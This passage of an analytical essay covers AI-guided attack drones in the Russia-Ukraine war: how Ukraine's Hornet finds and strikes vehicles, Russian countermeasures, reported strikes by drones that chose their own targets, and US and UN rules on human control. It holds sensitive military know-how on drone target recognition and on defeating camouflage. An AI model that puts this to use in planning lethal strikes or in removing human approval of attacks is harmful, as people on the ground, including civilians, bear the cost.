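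Ten thousand in three months is small next to Ukraine's target of 7 million FPV drones for 2026. Nobody seems to have published a count of FPV drones with guidance modules. NPR found that dozens of Ukrainian units use the TFL-1 drone, which could mean hundreds of aircraft or many thousands.

The Hornet's success rate is just as uncertain. The Singapore research institute RSIS, in *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), cited 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 that analysts could assess. Dividing that number by the monthly use of Hornets would give a meaningless hit rate of about 4 percent, because the two figures cover different months and targets, and analysts can only assess strikes that leave evidence. The price is also unclear. The Insider gives $10,000 to $11,000, while Shumlianskyi quotes an estimate of under €5,000.

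In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an Azov officer explained how the drones are used. Commanders divide the roads among units, intelligence officers decide which kinds of vehicle to prioritize, and crews send out drones to hunt for them. The software helps with navigation, recognizes vehicles and guides the final dive. According to The Insider, it looks for signs such as the Russian military's black license plates or vehicle tracks, then ranks the possible targets and lets the operator choose.

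This goes well beyond locking onto an object that a pilot has already found. Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer, nonetheless dismissed the Hornet's "smart AI" as preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). Kuzyakin has reason to belittle a Ukrainian weapon, but his description is close to what the drone's users say, and algorithms that navigate and recognize trucks are enough for this campaign.

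The Hornet also succeeded in the conditions earlier critics had thought most favorable. It has fixed wings, like the drones on which terminal guidance worked in 2025, and it attacks vehicles on open roads, a use Michael had called promising in March 2025. There is less evidence that the software now works as well on quadcopters used to find soldiers among trees. The Ukrainian news agency УНН still found in *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (September 2026) that AI could not fully replace the operator.

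The Hornet also relies on radio. Its basic version flies up to 50 kilometers, and Azov extended that to as much as 250, partly by changing the engine and installing Starlink and other links that the officer would not name. The longer range therefore comes partly from better radio as well as from AI. RSIS went too far in writing that AI guidance eliminates the need for a link and makes the drone immune to jamming. That is true of the final dive, but crews who want to see the target and approve the strike still need a connection.

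Ukraine's defense ministry presents AI as a way for these drones to operate under heavy electronic warfare, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). The Azov officer gave jamming less weight, estimating that it made up about 10 percent of Russian efforts against drones. That share could be low because of the new guidance and links, since an army has little reason to rely on jamming that no longer works.

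### Defenses against drones that need no link

If jamming cannot stop a drone, the defender has to hit it, block its path or make its camera useless. All of these are difficult on a long road, and Russia has to guard more road as Ukraine's drones fly deeper. The Azov officer said that Russia was posting people with shotguns every 50 meters along critical routes. At that spacing, a 250-kilometer road needs 5,000 posts, each with enough people to work in shifts.

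Nets are cheaper, but drones get in through holes and entrances. Russian assessments quoted by Shumlianskyi rated nets along roads as ineffective against the Hornet and favored interceptor drones, which chase and ram the attacker. Russian crews have also fitted their vehicles with cages, then spines and, most recently, nylon netting. In *Meet Russia's latest anti-drone armor* (2026), Axe estimated that the netting might give a vehicle a few extra minutes.

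Deceiving the camera is the defense aimed most directly at AI. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb attacked Russian bombers on their airfields with drones that Ukraine said could fall back on AI when they lost signal. Russian crews then repainted aircraft and laid tires on them to make them look less like the images stored in a drone's memory. In 2026, trucks appeared in bold white stripes and swirls, similar to the dazzle camouflage on First World War ships. AI experts consulted for Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* expected any vivid pattern to work only for a short time.

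Developers can photograph a new paint pattern and retrain the software to recognize it. Ukraine is well placed to do this. Its defense ministry has opened a platform with about 5 million labeled battlefield images to Ukrainian companies, The Insider reported. Paint also does little against an operator who can still see the video, because a person can easily recognize a striped truck. Smoke, darkness and real concealment are harder to overcome because they hide the target from both the software and the operator.

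Jamming is therefore still somewhat useful to Russia, particularly before the operator has approved a target. A crew that loses the video at that point has to abandon the strike or leave it to the software. The Insider reported that a Hornet without contact with its operator selects a target and attacks by itself. The Azov officer confirmed that the technology allows this, but said the corps' policy is to leave the decision to the operator.

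## What happens to the human decision to strike

Mittal does not appear to have published a view on whether a person should approve each drone strike. His journal papers are about how well drones and counter-drone weapons perform, and his January 2025 *Forbes* column, as Euromaidan Press summarized it, was about detecting fiber-optic drones. The question still follows from his argument, because a drone that can finish an attack without a radio link can do so after its crew has lost the means to stop it.

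Military writers usually describe human control with three terms, which The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* defines. With a human in the loop, a weapon can attack only after a person authorizes it. With a human on the loop, it needs no authorization, but a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody authorizes, supervises or intervenes. These terms can be unclear in practice because a crew may choose a target and then lose the ability to call off the attack.

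### When control ends

A pilot who steers by radio can change targets or break off the attack until impact, as long as the link holds. If jamming cuts the link, the drone usually fails to reach its target, so the attack tends to end when the pilot loses control. A fiber-optic cable gives the pilot the same control and is not exposed to jamming.

Target lock changes this because a person chooses the target, but nobody can stop the attack if the link is then lost. Suppose a pilot selects a truck from 500 meters away and a jammer cuts the link one second later. At 100 kilometers per hour, the drone still has about 17 seconds to fly. If the soldiers in the truck climb out with their hands up, the crew may see it through another drone's camera but can't call off the strike.

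Artillery crews have always worked this way. A gunner cannot recall a shell, which may be in the air for more than 17 seconds. But a shell lands near where the gunner aimed, whereas a drone follows an object, and its software may switch to a different one on the way.

When the drone selects its own target, a person decides only where it should search and what it should look for. After launch, a supervisor can stop the attack only while the link to the drone works.

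| Design | Last point at which a person can choose the target | Last point at which a person can call off the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Radio control | Impact, if the link holds | Impact, if the link holds |
| Fiber-optic cable | Impact, unless the cable breaks | Impact, unless the cable breaks |
| Target lock, then loss of the link | Before the link fails | Before the link fails, possibly seconds after lock-on |
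| Selection by the drone, without a link | Before launch, and only as an area or type of target | Before launch |

One aircraft can fall into more than one row. A Hornet can attack by itself after losing contact with its operator, so whether a person approves the strike may depend on both a software setting and Russian jamming.

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey of the American Society for AI argued that approving every strike requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with enough attention. Carey wrote that in the heavily jammed belt along the front, the human role often ends at lock-on. This limits supervision, but a person still chooses the target.

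### Reported cases of drones choosing targets

Russia's V2U attack drone appears to go further. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS study, Bondar (2026) concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat and had kept deploying it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer capable of running recognition software but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drones. The drones also flew through jammed areas, seemed to pick their own targets and used visual markings to coordinate in groups.

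The missing radio is strong evidence that nobody steered these drones, but weaker evidence that they chose their targets, since a drone without a radio could also fly to a target its crew had picked in advance. Bondar's conclusion that they chose their targets relies on their behavior, which is hard to interpret from outside. The same study describes a Lancet attack on a fast-moving Ukrainian drone boat that might look like the work of AI, but Ukrainian specialists who analyzed the footage thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

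On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by *The New York Times*, reported that the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside, which cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer in the drone that hit the city was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain, along with code that showed what kinds of objects the software could recognize.

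Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin, according to The Insider. The rest of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the wreckage reporters photographed came from other drones. Still, the missing antennas, the radio silence and the stored code all support the same conclusion.

Russian operators had sent the drone to that particular gas station, and the AI only had to pick out something there, probably a propane tank. The Insider reported that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching one. A person chose to attack a gas station in a city, and a navigation or steering failure determined where the drone exploded. The strike is therefore poor evidence about how well software can tell soldiers from civilians.

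Bondar called it the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians, although the April study had already linked such drones to civilian casualties. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties survived or their deaths were less well documented. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That claim is slightly overstated because operators had selected the gas station.

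The claim about Ukraine is older but has less evidence to support it. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, said ten of its drones had hunted and killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar in 2024 in what the company called "Terminator Mode." According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he said the drones sent back no video and had no connection to their crew, and the company had not repeated the trial. Without video, somebody else must have observed the results, perhaps with another drone. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the story.

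Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) noted in August that Kyiv had not confirmed the test near Chasiv Yar. According to Meduza's summary of the *New York Times* investigation, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defense minister until July 2026, said Ukraine's forces were testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. Those tests involve the same kind of weapon, but they are separate from the Chasiv Yar test and have no reported deaths. Fedorov had also left office by the time he spoke, as Farrell (2026) makes clear in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*. Kokhanovskyy's word is therefore still the only support for the 2024 killings.

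### Why Ukraine wants people to decide

Officially, Ukraine does not use weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It is less clear how binding this policy is. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* described a ban on fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, and said officials were discussing with defense companies whether to loosen it. Small Wars Journal described a broader ban on any use of AI in the final stage. That can't be right as stated, because Ukraine openly uses AI to guide weapons in that stage.

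In early 2025 Ukraine seems to have had no formal rule on human control of strikes. Bondar, who once advised the Ukrainian government, told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that there was only a white paper without legal force and a shared view among the military branches that a person had to be able to stop a strike. They held this view because the software produced too many false positives. In one case it classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the mistake convinced the people involved that they could not leave the decision to a machine.

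False positives are especially troublesome when real targets are rare. Suppose a drone's software examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are enemy vehicles. It recognizes 90 percent of the enemy vehicles and mistakes 2 percent of the other objects for enemy vehicles. It will then flag 9 real targets and about 20 false ones, so roughly two-thirds of its attacks would hit the wrong thing. If half of the 1,000 objects were enemy vehicles, the same software would flag 450 real targets and 10 false ones. The safety of letting a drone choose its targets therefore depends heavily on where it searches. Target lock avoids this problem because a person has already picked the object.

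Carey's proposal uses that difference. Commanders would divide the battlefield into areas, rate the risk to civilians and friendly troops in each, and load the ratings into the drone before launch. The drone could choose targets freely in an empty stretch of enemy territory but not near a hospital, and its permission would expire after a set time. It would have less freedom when navigation errors made its position uncertain.

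The weakness is that civilians and soldiers move. A commander who learns that a family has entered an open area cannot update a drone that has no link. Carey's Lieber Institute essay makes much the same objection to relying only on instructions that the crew sets before launch. Short time limits would reduce the danger but not remove it, and staff would have to keep producing new maps.

Carey also doubted that a person's approval is worth much when it takes only seconds, and called the practice "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature." The Cipher Brief raised a similar concern about Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyzes video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds. One analyst could not check them properly, but twenty on duty at a time would have almost 17 minutes for each, so the number of targets does not by itself make the check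 meaningless. Much depends on how many people an army assigns to it and how often they overrule the software.

### Soldiers' lives and the case against machine selection

The danger to drone crews is a strong argument for more autonomy. The Cipher Brief reported that one Ukrainian brigade had lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in one week, during a campaign by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Ukrainian front-line units had 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength, and some had as little as 30 percent. Fedorov argued that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible. "That is how we save the lives of our soldiers," he said, according to NV.

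This is a good reason to move people away from the front, but they could still decide on strikes from somewhere safer. In late 2025 Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while operators controlled them remotely. Fedorov's near-term goal was to let pilots fly drones from anywhere in the country. Both require reliable communication links, so jamming makes it harder to protect soldiers without giving up human control.

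Opponents of autonomous weapons have several objections, and better software would resolve only some of them. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, and take precautions. Small Wars Journal argued that these duties call for human judgment, and that when a machine chooses the target, it becomes unclear whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state should answer for a mistake. An academic cited by Tom's Hardware described the reported killings near Chasiv Yar as a theft of human dignity, an objection that would apply even if the drones never made a mistake.

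Carey says responsibility stays with the commander, who chose to use a particular weapon in a particular place. The Zaporizhzhia strike gives this some support, since someone sent the drone to a gas station. The strike also partly addresses the concern in Small Wars Journal that autonomous drones leave little evidence, because investigators could read the images and code stored on the computer. They would have learned much less if the computer had been encrypted or destroyed in the explosion.

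### American and international rules

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Small Wars Journal pointed out that the directive leaves some doubt about what level is appropriate, particularly when the enemy is jamming.

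The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. According to The Cipher Brief, it allows weapons to select and attack targets under human supervision when defending a base or vehicle against attacks too fast for a person to handle. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can similarly destroy incoming Russian drones without separate approval for each one. The case for autonomy is much easier to make here, since the targets are machines and a delay could lead to deaths on the ground.

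Michael Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, ChinaTalk's discussion with him, described generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater risk than killer drones. If so, requiring a person in the loop would not be enough, because that person might rely on the same faulty information as the software.

International rules are at an earlier stage. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts specific kinds of weapons. Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the treaty's 128 member states had agreed on basic elements for defining autonomous weapons and their use.

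The agreement does not create a new legal duty. In the United Nations transcript, the official who introduced the group's chair described the text as elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature," which leaves open whether a treaty will follow. In March, Reuters had described the text under discussion as non-binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down," but also found that a record number of states now wanted to negotiate binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 such states in August. The United States, China and Russia have tended to resist binding rules. The experts left the next step to the existing treaty's Review Conference in November 2026.

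Whether a drone counts as a lethal autonomous weapon depends on the definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A drone with target lock would probably not meet this definition because a person selects the target, even if nobody can stop the drone afterward. The V2U would meet it if Bondar is right. The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify because a person selected the gas station and the software selected the object within it.

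### Jamming, manpower and scale

Jamming gives an army a good reason to automate the last stretch of a drone's flight. It is a weaker reason to automate the choice of target, because a person can often make that choice before the link fails. Jamming leaves the choice to the drone only when the link fails before anyone has seen the target, as might happen with a truck on a road far behind the front.

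Russia may have had that problem. Bondar lists electronic warfare and the loss of satellite navigation among the pressures that led Russia to build drones that select their own targets, but also heavy losses of equipment and troops. Ukrainian officials give mixed reasons too. In June 2026, while still minister, Fedorov called cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them the next step, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026). He expected Russia to eventually find a defense against Ukraine's current medium-range drones and wanted an answer ready. That defense could be jamming or interceptors, and large numbers of cheap drones would help against both.

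A shortage of pilots is a more general reason for autonomy, because an army that wants to fly far more drones than it has pilots needs software even if every control link works. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Ukrainian developers were testing coordinated swarms partly to ease the burden on operators. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defense ministry's AI center, told the agency that the aim was efficiency, not "100% autonomy."

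An army can save a lot of manpower while people still make every decision to strike. Suppose a drone flies itself for 20 minutes, finds a possible target and sends a picture to an operator, who needs 30 seconds to approve or reject it. One operator could handle up to 40 such drones. The real number would be lower, because several drones might find targets at once and some pictures would take longer to judge. But the example suggests that an army with many drones first needs software that flies and searches. Software that also decides to strike becomes attractive when there are too many drones for the operators to handle, or when jamming blocks the pictures.
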